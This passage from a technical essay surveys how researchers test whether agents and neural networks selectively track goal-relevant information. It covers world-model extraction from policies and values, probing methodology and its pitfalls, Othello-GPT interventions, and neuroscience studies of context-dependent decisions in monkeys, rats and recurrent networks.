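Richens and colleagues write that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They add that it doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. Some researchers want evidence about an agent's internal structure. In the essay *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, behavioural equivalence "gets no credit". One of the essay's examples is the Good Regulator theorem of 1970, which is supposed to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues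 criticise that theorem too, since a policy that always takes the same action could count as a model under it. Their own theorem is much more informative, because it recovers actual transition probabilities. But it recovers them from behaviour, so by the essay's standard it wouldn't count as evidence about internal structure either.

### What a single goal reveals

With only one goal, an observer learns much less from the policy. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated exactly how much. Their observer starts with no idea of the transition probabilities and then learns which policy earns the most reward. An agent with 5 actions in each of 20 states has 5²⁰ possible deterministic policies. Harwood and colleagues proved that each of these is the best policy in an equal share of all possible environments.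 Learning which one is best therefore provides log₂(5²⁰) bits, or

20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits.

The complete transition model has 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits describe only a small part of it. The 46-bit figure is the same for any reward that depends only on the state, provided some states earn more than others. It covers the policy across all 20 states, and each choice among the five actions carries at most 2.3 bits.

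The calculation assumes an optimal agent without memory that sees the full state. It also relies on almost every randomly chosen environment having exactly one best policy, with a definite best action in each state. The room isn't typical of these environments, because its wall colour never affects what the agent should do, and for a given position of the agent and the key, the same move is often best wherever the box is. We therefore can't use the formula to work out how much of the room an agent could ignore.

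Many agents also learn values, which contain more information than their choices do. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, developed a way to extract a transition model from them. For a goal g, the value of action a in state s satisfies

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and V(s′, g) the value of continuing from s′. Agents normally learn Q from experience in an environment whose probabilities P are fixed. Letcher and colleagues take Q, the policy and the rewards as given, and solve for P.

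The values for one goal may not be enough to work out where each move leads. If a maze has a reward only at the exit, all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the values don't show which of those squares a move leads to. The values for a second goal elsewhere in the maze can distinguish them. Letcher and colleagues proved that when moves have random outcomes, as many goals as there are states are enough for almost any choice of rewards. When outcomes are certain, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards, though the maze is an exception.

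In practice, the researchers could extract an accurate transition model from agents trained on only four goals. The agents controlled Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and each goal was a position for the fingertip. The values the agents learned were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted transition model was only 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model for three goals the agents had never practised: a fingertip position twice as far out as any in training, a particular pair of joint angles, and a target speed of rotation. All three policies were close to optimal when tested.

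The Reacher agents learned about speed, which mattered for every goal they had. Although the goals were all positions, the arm's speed determines where the fingertip goes next. The extraction method evaluates the value function at states and goals that the researchers choose, so it provides good evidence that the trained network contains information about how the arm moves, but not about which facts are in the activations while the arm is reaching for a particular target.

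Letcher and colleagues also compared two agents that drove a simulated car up a hill, one trained on position goals and the other on velocity goals. The world models extracted from the two agents were almost identical, which suggests that what an agent learns about transitions may not depend much on its training goals. However, the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They shared most of their errors, so some of the resemblance may come from the training or extraction method.

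### Models that are accurate only in places

Richens and colleagues assume that a single failure rate covers every goal up to depth n. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unrealistic for large environments. They prove that if a deterministic agent without memory is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which the agent does worse than that rate allows. This is because small shortfalls multiply over repeated steps. If an agent is 1% less likely than an optimal agent to succeed at a step, and must repeat that step 100 times, it will succeed only 37% as often.

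They therefore assess one transition at a time. For each transition, they set either-or goals that depend only on its probability, and check whether the agent's choices are consistent with the true value. If they are, the transition is "certified", and the error in the estimate is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

In one comparison at n = 100, this method gave a bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from Richens and colleagues' formula. But it requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance. Lu and colleagues found that certified estimates were more accurate than uncertified ones, but this is partly built in, because the method rejects a transition when the agent's choices don't fit the true value.

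They also tried the method in a maze with 625 states, using an agent that planned with an incomplete model built from random exploration. The agent consistently took near-optimal routes to reach a key and a door placed at certified transitions. When they placed a pen and some paper at uncertified transitions, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Lu and colleagues make no claim about what the agent's model contains at uncertified transitions, since poor performance there could result from bad planning or a bad model.

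The gaps in an agent's world model reflect what it has failed to master and stay the same whichever option it is pursuing, so they don't show that it tracks only what its current option needs. If an agent had mastered both keys and boxes, Lu and colleagues could certify the transitions for both, even if the agent stopped representing the box whenever it went for the key.

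## How probes can test for selective tracking

Theorems about an agent's choices across many goals don't determine what its activations contain when it is halfway to the key. To find out, an experimenter can put the agent in the same situation with two different goals and compare how well a probe decodes the box's position.

### The same room under two goals

Suppose the agent first sees the whole room, with the key on one of four squares and the box at one of five stops. A screen then hides everything except the agent's own square. The goal is to leave by the door in half the runs and by the gate in the other half. The experimenter probes for both the key and the box under both goals. If the agent tracks selectively, the key should be easier to read under the door goal and the box easier to read under the gate goal. The box being harder to read than the key under any goal would not produce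 this pattern, nor would one goal making every reading worse.

An agent given a different goal soon takes a different path, so the experimenter can record one sequence of observations and moves and feed it to the network twice, changing only the goal and collecting the activations each time. The moves should be ones the agent would make under either goal, such as the first few steps out of a corner. Otherwise the network may be put in a situation that never arises in normal use.

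Next, the experimenter divides the data into one part for training the probes, one for choosing among them and one for the final test. All the steps of an episode, under both goals, have to go into the same part. The box stays put during an episode, so a probe trained on step 4 might get step 5 right only because it has memorised the answer for that episode.

A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), which takes weighted sums of the activations x and turns them into a probability for each possible answer. The simplest nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The experimenter trains a separate probe for each combination of variable, goal and layer, with the same amount of data for each goal.

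Raw accuracies are hard to compare, since a guess is right 20% of the time for the box and 25% for the key. A normalised score corrects for this:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

This table uses invented numbers to illustrate what three hypotheses predict. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, so a box probe that is right 92% of the time scores 0.9.

| Measurement, with the room hidden | Full tracking | Focus | Storage elsewhere, retrieval on demand |
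|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Key, gate goal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Box, gate goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Box, door goal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wall colour, either goal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Box, door goal, probing the rest of the agent's memory | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Goal changes from door to gate midway | Goes straight to the box | Searches for the box | Goes straight to the box |

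The wall-colour row is the same in every column, so it can't help to choose between these hypotheses.

Transformers could plausibly store the box's position elsewhere, since they can look back at earlier inputs and needn't copy it forward. Li, Cao and Cheung found something similar in a language model doing a planning task. Their probe recovered objects' locations from the activations at the words naming those objects, and adding the activations from which the model chose its next action didn't improve the results. The hypothesis that an agent forgets the position outright therefore applies mainly to recurrent networks, or to transformers whose context no longer includes the first view of the room.

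The last row relies on behaviour, and an agent can fail that test without having lost any information. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a transformer on the shortest taxi routes between points in Manhattan. A probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, and 99% of the routes the network generated were valid. Replacing 1% of the turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid routes to 67%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 9%. The network usually had a readable record of its location but often couldn't recover from a detour. An agent that fails after a change of goal may also have a record of where the box is but a poor transition model.

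A goal that names one exit also makes the other exit useless. An agent that stops tracking the box when told to leave by the door is leaving out what its goal doesn't require, but it might still track an alternative it could take. To test that, the goal has to stay "get out". The experimenter can steer the agent's choice by placing the key either so near that the door is always quicker or so far that the gate always is. If each box position is as common in one case as in the other, the agent's choice doesn't indicate where the box is. This setup can't detect an agent that keeps only the bit "the gate is now the quicker way out", because that bit never changes while the agent is heading for the door. Detecting such an agent would require other episodes, in which the box sometimes slides, and a probe trained on the bit itself.

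### Information from the input and the route

An experimenter who can't hide the box can at least measure how much the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score that simple features of the input already allow the "floor" and the best score that the full input allows the "ceiling". He then expresses a probe's score as a share of the gap between them:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

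A baseline that uses only the text can be nearly as accurate as a probe. In 2024, researchers reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg found that a simple classifier given only the words of the conversation was right 92% to 98% of the time.

The ceiling matters when the goal affects what the agent sees. If there is no screen and the box slides now and then, an agent on its way to the key may see the box less often than an agent heading for the gate. The probe would then do worse under the door goal even if both agents remembered everything they saw. Garg showed this effect in small transformers that combined the results of simulated studies. When he switched to noisier data, the probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The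 network's share of the gap rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower score was not evidence that the network had stopped tracking the quantity.

The agent's route can also affect a probe's results. An agent with the gate goal soon stands next to the box, so a probe that detects only the agent's position can predict the box's location. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated network that moved from a central square to one of several goals. Late in each trial, the network's position could vary with its goal, so the researchers did not attribute differences in its activity at that stage to the goal alone.

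Replaying the same moves under both goals removes this problem. Where that isn't possible, the experimenter can use conditional probing, a method that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conditional probing*. It compares a probe that sees some baseline information B together with the activations to a probe that sees only B:

performance(B and activations) − performance(B).

For the room, B would include the agent's square, the step number and the current view. Conditional probing gives the activations full credit for information that B lacks. Training one probe on the activations and another on B, then subtracting their scores, can miss this information. Suppose the agent's square reveals the box's stop in 70% of cases, and the activations encode the stop only in the other 30%. The probe on the activations would do worse than the probe on B, so the subtraction would give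 a negative result, even though the activations supply exactly what B lacks.

Information can enter even earlier, through the input embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that represent each possible input before any layer processes it. In 2026, a researcher trained small transformers on seven kinds of sequence, including routes through London, Manhattan and Boston. Probes located the current place on a grid far better in the trained networks than in an untrained one. Transplanting activations from one route into another made the network behave as if it were in the other place, but about three-quarters of this effect was already present in the embeddings. The network had mostly learned which places occur near one another, so the probe's success was weak evidence that the network worked out its location from the route.

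Before training networks on two further tasks, the same researcher publicly predicted that they would not encode facts they didn't need for predicting the next item in a sequence. The prediction was wrong on both tasks. In one, a maze, the next step depends on the current square and the goal but not on the starting square, yet late in the route a probe identified the starting square 20% of the time, compared with 5% in an untrained network. Facts can evidently remain in the activations after they stop being useful. A high score for the box when the goal is the door might therefore be left over from the first view of the room, and need not mean that the agent is monitoring the other exit.

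### Probes that work out the answer themselves

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an extreme example, from a maze task, of a probe computing a quantity itself instead of reading it from the representation. A multilayer probe for the travel time to a goal scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a learned representation of the goal. It scored just as well on a random transformation of the goal's coordinates and on the two raw coordinates. The probe had enough capacity to learn the layout of the maze, so its score provided no information about the learned representation.

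Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can do by itself by giving it a second task with random answers. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which tag went with which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real task may have come from its greater ability to memorise.

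A control score can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.5% on a random-tag task even though other evidence suggested it was highly selective, and questioned the assumption that success on such a task must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the correct labels, so the probe's complexity counts toward the total.

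A suitable control for the room is to swap the box labels between episodes and retrain the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this check on networks that tracked a hidden state through a sequence. In a task with two possible answers, probes trained on swapped labels had 50% accuracy, while the real probes were right almost every time. If a probe trained on swapped labels beats chance on new episodes, either something has leaked between the training and test data, or the labels follow a pattern unrelated to the box. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) refines the method by swapping labels only between states at the same position in a sequence. In the room, this would mean swapping labels only between episodes at the same step, with the agent on the same square. The real probe should then do better than the control, since information about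 the agent's progress would help both equally.

### What Othello-GPT's board can and cannot show

An untrained network of the same design provides another baseline, because even random weights pass on some information from the input. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used this baseline to study Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. The network received only lists of moves and learned to predict a legal next move 99.99% of the time. A nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of the board's squares using the trained network's activations, but about 26% using those of an untrained copy.

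The same study shows how easily researchers can probe the wrong place. The 1.7% error was at the seventh of eight layers, while the error at the first layer was 11.3%. Timing also mattered, since moderately sized probes did best on squares that had been in their current state for a while, but not for too long.

Linear probes misread at least 20% of squares at every layer, which suggested that Othello-GPT did not encode the board in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that it does encode the board linearly, but by whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, so its code for a black disc reverses every turn. When Garg repeated the comparison, a linear probe was right for 74% of squares with the labels "black", "white" and "empty", and for 99% with "mine", "theirs" and "empty".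 A linear probe for the box could fail in the same way if the agent encoded the box's position relative to itself. Before concluding that the agent doesn't encode the box, the experimenter has to try different layers, moments and descriptions of the box's position, and search equally hard under both goals.

Othello-GPT seems to compute the board. Garg calculated that a program that remembers who placed each disc, but never flips any, would be right for about 80% of squares, so the 99% must reflect the flips as well. It is unclear why the network computes the board. Li, Cao and Cheung point out that most of an Othello board can be recovered from the list of legal moves. A network that kept only what it needed to predict legal moves would therefore keep nearly the whole board, as would a network with a general model of the game, so decoding the board can't distinguish the two.

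Only boards that differ but allow the same legal moves can show whether a network tracks the whole board or just what it needs to work out those moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The output boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. This suggests that the networks had recovered, in the researchers' words, "enough of" the board to work out what was legal. The result is evidence of a task-specific abstraction, but it doesn't show that agents track only what their current option needs, because the task never changed and the networks had no inactive option to ignore.

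*MetaOthello* (2026) comes closer to a crossed design by training one network on several versions of the rules, under which the same moves can lead to different boards. But some sequences of moves are legal in two versions, and the network then has to allow for both boards in its predictions, so neither is irrelevant. A test of focus needs a task like the room, where the goal determines which part of the state matters.

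### Changing the representation

Since a network may not use what a probe can read, Li, Hopkins and colleagues also intervened on Othello-GPT. They repeatedly adjusted the activations x so that the probe would report a board B′ with one square altered:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far it is from B′, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers did not adjust the activations. The network was evidently using the representation the probe found.

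They had to edit five successive layers to get this result. When they changed a disc at only one layer, the next layer could change it back using information the edit had not changed. Someone who edited only one layer might have concluded that the network did not use the board. The single-layer edits that had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B's choices in text grids may have failed for the same reason.

Deleting information can be just as inconclusive. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could read task variables from a network that solved Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the activation directions the probes relied on changed the network's behaviour only slightly, about as much as removing random directions. The network may not have used those variables, or it may have also held the same information in other directions. Training a new probe after the deletion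 would help distinguish these possibilities, since its success would show that the information was still there.

A large enough edit may also change behaviour simply by disrupting the network. A convincing edit of the box's position would send the agent to one particular stop, while a random change of the same size would not.

Tracking is harder to test when the option that needs it is inactive. Moving the represented box beside the plate can make an agent turn round if its goal is "get out", but if its goal is the door, the edit should not affect its next step even if it tracks the box perfectly. The experimenter can instead make the edit, let the agent walk a few steps, and then change the goal to the gate while the box is still hidden. If the agent goes to the edited position, it was keeping the box's position in the representation the experimenter changed. If it goes to the true position,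 it had also stored the position elsewhere.

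## Networks cued to use one feature and ignore another

For over a decade, neuroscientists have used a simple form of the crossed design to study how brains ignore distractions. They show a subject a stimulus with two features, such as colour and direction of movement, and a cue indicates which feature determines the correct response. Each feature matters under one of the cues, unlike the wall colour in the room. Researchers have also trained artificial networks on these tasks, and they can inspect and alter every connection in those networks.

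### Monkeys judging motion or colour

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to watch a display of red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. On each trial, one colour outnumbered the other, and some of the dots drifted together to one side. A symbol on the screen showed whether to judge the dots by motion or by colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The two features varied independently in strength and direction, so they often pointed to opposite targets.

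The researchers tested a common theory that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the regions that make the decision. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex, in and around an area that helps control eye movements, and analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that mixed several neurons. Most neurons responded to a combination of motion, colour, cue and choice, so the researchers used regression to find a pattern of activity across the whole population for each variable. Each pattern works much like a linear probe.

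In monkey A, both features reached the prefrontal cortex regardless of which one the cue made relevant. When the monkey was supposed to ignore motion, strong motion shifted the activity further along the motion pattern than moderate motion did when the monkey was supposed to use it. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the moderate motion had a large effect. Monkey F's activity showed the same result for motion, but its colour signal was too ambiguous to confirm or reject early selection.

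### How a network can ignore what it still holds

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. At every step, the network received a noisy value for motion, another for colour, and a signal for the cue. Training rewarded only the correct answer at the end of the trial. The trained network's output did not depend on the irrelevant feature, although its activity still reflected that feature's strength.

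A small example with two dimensions shows how this can work. Let the network's activity be a point (x, y), where x is the running total of evidence for the right-hand target. Every point with y = 0 is stable when there is no input, so the network can hold any total. Such a row of stable points is called a line attractor. A pulse of motion favouring the right-hand target moves the activity by (1, 1), and a pulse of colour favouring the same target moves it by (1, −1). The cue determines how the activity settles afterwards:

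- motion cue: dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −y
- colour cue: dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = −y

Under the motion cue, x + y stays constant while y shrinks to zero. A motion pulse therefore takes the activity from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (2, 0), which adds 2 to the total. A colour pulse takes it to (1, −1) and then back to (0, 0). Under the colour cue, x − y stays constant, so only colour pulses add to the total.

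The lasting effect of a pulse **i** on the total is the dot product

**s** · **i**,

where **s** is what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. Here **s** is (1, 1) under the motion cue and (1, −1) under the colour cue. The irrelevant pulse enters the network at full strength, and the network's own dynamics then undo its effect. In the trained network, which has many more dimensions, the traces of motion and colour lie in separate directions, so an observer can read both while the input lasts.

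The network holds only the current value of the irrelevant feature. Suppose that under the motion cue the motion pulses add up to three more for the right than for the left, while the colour pulses add up to three more for the left. The activity ends at (6, 0), where it would have ended with any other sequence of colours. No probe could recover the colour total from that final activity, though one could have detected each colour pulse as it arrived.

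The researchers fed both features straight into the network, which had no earlier stage that could have blocked one of them. The result shows that a network can solve the task without early selection, but not that it would use late selection if early selection were also possible.

### Rich and lazy training

Networks with the same design and task can either keep or discard the irrelevant feature, depending on how training begins. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a feedforward network, which processes each input in a single pass and has no memory. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. Each input was a blurred spot on a five-by-five grid of pixels, together with a cue that indicated whether to report the spot's horizontal or vertical position.

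The researchers varied the scale of the random initial input-to-hidden weights from 0.01 to 3 and trained 30 networks at each setting. With large initial weights, the hidden layer already responds differently to every combination of inputs, so training mostly adjusts the output weights. This is called lazy training. With small initial weights, training has to build the hidden layer's responses, which the researchers call rich training.

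After lazy training, the hidden layer reflected both coordinates under both cues. After rich training, it mainly reflected the horizontal position under the horizontal cue and the vertical position under the vertical cue. A focused network would show this pattern in the crossed design. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks handled noisy inputs better. It took nine dimensions to describe 95% of the variation in the hidden layer after lazy training, and six after rich training. The lazy networks needed eight of their nine dimensions to perform at their best, while the rich networks needed only three of their six.

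The rich networks discarded the irrelevant coordinate by switching units off. Suppose a hidden unit computes

ReLU(h + 5a − 5b),

where h is the horizontal position, from −2 to 2. Under the horizontal cue, a = 1 and b = 0, so the unit's output is h + 5 and varies with the position. Under the vertical cue, a = 0 and b = 1, so h − 5 is always negative and the output is zero. The unit then carries no information about h. Up to about 60% of the units in the rich networks responded under only one cue. When the researchers silenced these units, accuracy fell to about 70%, but silencing the units that responded under both cues did no harm.

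Even networks that started with large weights learned to compress the irrelevant feature when the researchers penalized large weights during training. The researchers also trained a deeper network on pictures of trees. With rich training, its early layers kept both features and its middle layers compressed the irrelevant one, so a probe's result would depend on the layer. With lazy training, every layer kept both features.

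### Comparing the networks with human brains

Flesch and colleagues also gave people the tree task. The trees varied in how many leaves and branches they had, and a coloured frame indicated which of two gardens each tree was for. Whether a tree would grow depended on its leafiness in one garden and its branchiness in the other. Participants learned this by trial and error, and their accuracy rose from 64% before the main training to 88% in the brain scanner.

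The researchers analysed scans from 31 people. For each brain region, they measured how much activity differed between every pair of trees and compared these differences with the predictions from each kind of network. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, mid-cingulate cortex and posterior parietal cortex matched the rich networks best. In the early visual cortex, activity mainly reflected branchiness in both gardens. People whose activity in those three regions was closer to the rich pattern also made choices that depended less on the irrelevant feature, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.38.

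The match doesn't show that these regions discard the irrelevant feature completely. A classifier trained on a feature in the garden where it was relevant could not reliably decode it in the other garden from any of the three regions. But for the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the p-value was 0.0275 against a strict threshold of 0.0125, so a trace may have remained. The scanner also took only one image every two seconds, and each tree was on screen for a second and a half, so an irrelevant feature could have entered a region and faded before the next image.

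The monkey recordings, which have a much finer time resolution, suggest that something like this happens. Flesch and colleagues reanalysed the data from Mante's experiment, focusing on 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared. In monkey A, the activity in this period fitted the rich pattern best, whereas earlier in the trial it reflected both features more equally. So part of the apparent conflict between the two studies arises because the researchers looked at different times in the trial. In monkey F, a model with only one feature fitted best. Flesch and colleagues published a correction later that year because the original figures had swapped the colour and motion labels.

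### Early and late selection

If an irrelevant feature is still visible in the prefrontal cortex, it may seem that the brain must select late. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, showed that this doesn't follow. The cue can change the input **i** as well as the selection vector **s**, and the task requires only that **s** · **i** be larger when the feature is relevant. They split the difference between the two contexts into

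Δ(**s** · **i**) = **s̄** · Δ**i** + Δ**s** · **ī**,

where Δ is the change between contexts and the bar marks the average over them. The term with Δ**i** measures the contribution of changes in the input, and the term with Δ**s** the contribution of changes in the dynamics.

In the two-dimensional example, there are at least three ways to stop a motion pulse from affecting the total:

| Treatment of the motion pulse | Input **i** | Selection vector **s** | Lasting effect **s** · **i** | Visible on arrival? |
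|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Irrelevant: dynamics change | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | Yes |
| Irrelevant: input changes direction | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | Yes |
| Irrelevant: input blocked | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | No |

A probe that detects the irrelevant pulse shows that the pulse isn't completely blocked, but it could still be partly blocked. When the input changes direction, an earlier brain region could be selecting between features even though the feature arrives at full strength.

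Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks, and most relied mainly on changes in the dynamics, as Mante's network had. But the team could also construct networks that used any mixture of the mechanisms, so ordinary training had found only a small part of the range of possible solutions. The average activity of the constructed networks looked much like that of the animals.

To distinguish some of the mechanisms, researchers trained rats to judge a rapid series of clicks by either location or pitch, depending on a cue. They measured how soon the brain's response to a click began to depend on the cue. The difference appeared almost at once in some of the seven rats with brain recordings and grew gradually in others. If the difference takes time to develop, a click just before the decision should have nearly the same influence whether it is relevant or not. The rats' choices fitted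 this prediction, with a correlation of −0.73 between the neural and behavioural measures. Good performance is therefore compatible with different mechanisms, even within one species.

The original monkey data don't settle the question either. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted two kinds of model to them, one in which the cue changed only the dynamics and one in which it changed only the inputs. Both fitted about equally well, and much better than a model in which neither could change. In the model with changing inputs, the irrelevant signal in monkey A was weaker by 38% for motion and 22% for colour, so most of it still got through. The researchers calculated that a brief artificial disturbance of the activity could distinguish between the models. The disturbance would grow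 for a while if the dynamics change with the cue, but fade if only the inputs do.

*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) shows that a network's connections limit which mechanism it can use. The researchers trained networks whose recurrent connections all worked through a single pattern of activity. These networks solved the task, but their selection vector stayed the same under both cues, so they had to change the input instead. The irrelevant feature was still clearly visible in their activity. The researchers then built a network with three such patterns, and it selected purely by changing its dynamics.

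### A readable feature that no longer drives the choice

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) challenged the claim that networks barely suppress the irrelevant feature. They trained 200 recurrent networks on the motion and colour task and summarised each one as a circuit of eight nodes: two for the cue, four for the sensory evidence and two for the choice. In all the main types of circuit they found, the cue inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature. When they weakened the corresponding connections in a full network, colour began to affect the network's choices even when the cue was for motion.

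However, a linear decoder trained on the same activity could read motion just as well when motion was irrelevant. When Langdon and Engel pushed the activity along the decoder's direction, the network's choices hardly changed, but pushing it along the direction for motion in their circuit shifted the choices towards one side. The network had suppressed motion along the direction that affected its choices and left it readable along another.

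They also found both kinds of direction in the monkey recordings. Their circuit model showed clear suppression of irrelevant features in both animals, and much of it disappeared when they removed the interactions between nodes, which made the model more like the earlier regressions. They could not stimulate the monkeys' neurons to test which direction mattered. But when the two features pointed to opposite targets, the irrelevant one was less suppressed on trials where the monkey chose wrongly than on trials where it chose correctly. We would expect this if suppression helps the monkey choose, though it is weaker evidence than an intervention.

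Langdon and Engel found that their networks also had a selection vector that changed with the cue, as in Mante's account, and concluded that suppression and late selection are two descriptions of the same mechanism. Other animal studies disagree on how much of the irrelevant feature remains encoded. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that the prefrontal cortex encodes both relevant and irrelevant features. By contrast, *Shifts in attention drive context-dependent subspace encoding in anterior cingulate cortex* (2024) reports suppression of the irrelevant sense in mice.

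In the room, a probe for the box could likewise find a direction the agent doesn't use. Langdon and Engel could identify the direction the network used because they had a model of the circuit, which helped them choose other directions to perturb.

### If the cue changed midway

Each of these experiments involves a single decision, and the cue stays the same until the subject has made it. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), which still uses the motion and colour task, a whole trial lasts 50 time steps. The cue also determines which feature matters, so the network never has to choose between two options or reconsider its choice. The network is like an agent told to leave by the door, which has no use for the box, rather than an agent told to leave by either exit.

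The irrelevant feature also stays in the input throughout the decision, so changing the cue partway through would test memory better. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the activity has reached (6, 0) under the motion cue when the cue changes to colour. The network has no record of the earlier colour pulses and would add the remaining ones to its motion total. A network that had kept a separate total for each feature could switch to the colour total.

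Flesch and colleagues suggest a third possibility in a recurrent version of their model. While the dots are on the screen, the network accumulates evidence about both features, but more slowly about the irrelevant one. The cue then gradually suppresses the irrelevant evidence during the delay before the response. The network would therefore still have some of that evidence if the cue changed while the dots were visible, but almost none if it changed late in the delay. Walking to the key with the box out of sight is more like the delay, so an agent that worked this way might still represent the box's location after two steps but not after twenty.

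## What probes find in agents trained in small simulated worlds

Unlike the networks in the motion and colour experiments, agents in simulated mazes and houses act for hundreds of steps and often must remember things they can no longer see. Most probing experiments on these agents look for facts like the position of a key, which the agent needs, or the colour of the walls, which it never needs. The results depend on whether training rewarded the agent for predicting what it would see.

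### Information about variables that never matter

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action when the agent can see only part of the state. One of their tasks was a T-shaped maze with a corridor about 50 squares long. A signal at the start showed whether the treasure lay up or down at the far end, and the agent had to remember it for the length of the corridor.

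The researchers compared the network's memory, h, with the "belief", b, which gives the probability of each possible state in light of everything the agent has observed and done. They measured how much one reveals about the other by their mutual information:

I(h; b) = E[log (p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b)))].

This is zero if h and b are independent. Dividing by log 2 converts it to bits, and each bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. The probabilities in the formula are unknown, so the researchers trained a second network, T, to give a score to any pair of memory and belief. Some pairs came from the same moment and others were mismatched. For any scoring function T,

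I(h; b) ≥ E[T(h, b)] over matched pairs − log E[e^T(h, b)] over mismatched pairs.

Training T to maximize the right-hand side gives an estimate of the mutual information. Unlike a linear probe, this method can detect information in any form, but a low estimate may only mean that T learned badly.

The maze has 102 states, with 51 places in each of two layouts. Identifying the state exactly takes log₂ 102 ≈ 6.7 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. Only one of those bits concerns the direction of the treasure, and the rest concern the agent's place in the corridor. The best move in the corridor is always to keep going, but the value of that move depends on the distance left. With a discount factor of 0.98 per step, a treasure worth 4 points is worth only about 1.5 from the start of the corridor. Tracking position therefore helps a network that learns values. Q*-irrelevance requires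 this tracking, but π*-irrelevance does not.

Next, the researchers added variables that had no effect on the task. Each followed a random walk, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step. During training, the memory's information about the maze rose while its information about the random walks fell, though not to zero. They found the same pattern in Mountain Hike, where the agent climbs a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude. In the maze, both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best policy, so an experimenter who probes an agent as soon as it performs well may underestimate how selective it will become.

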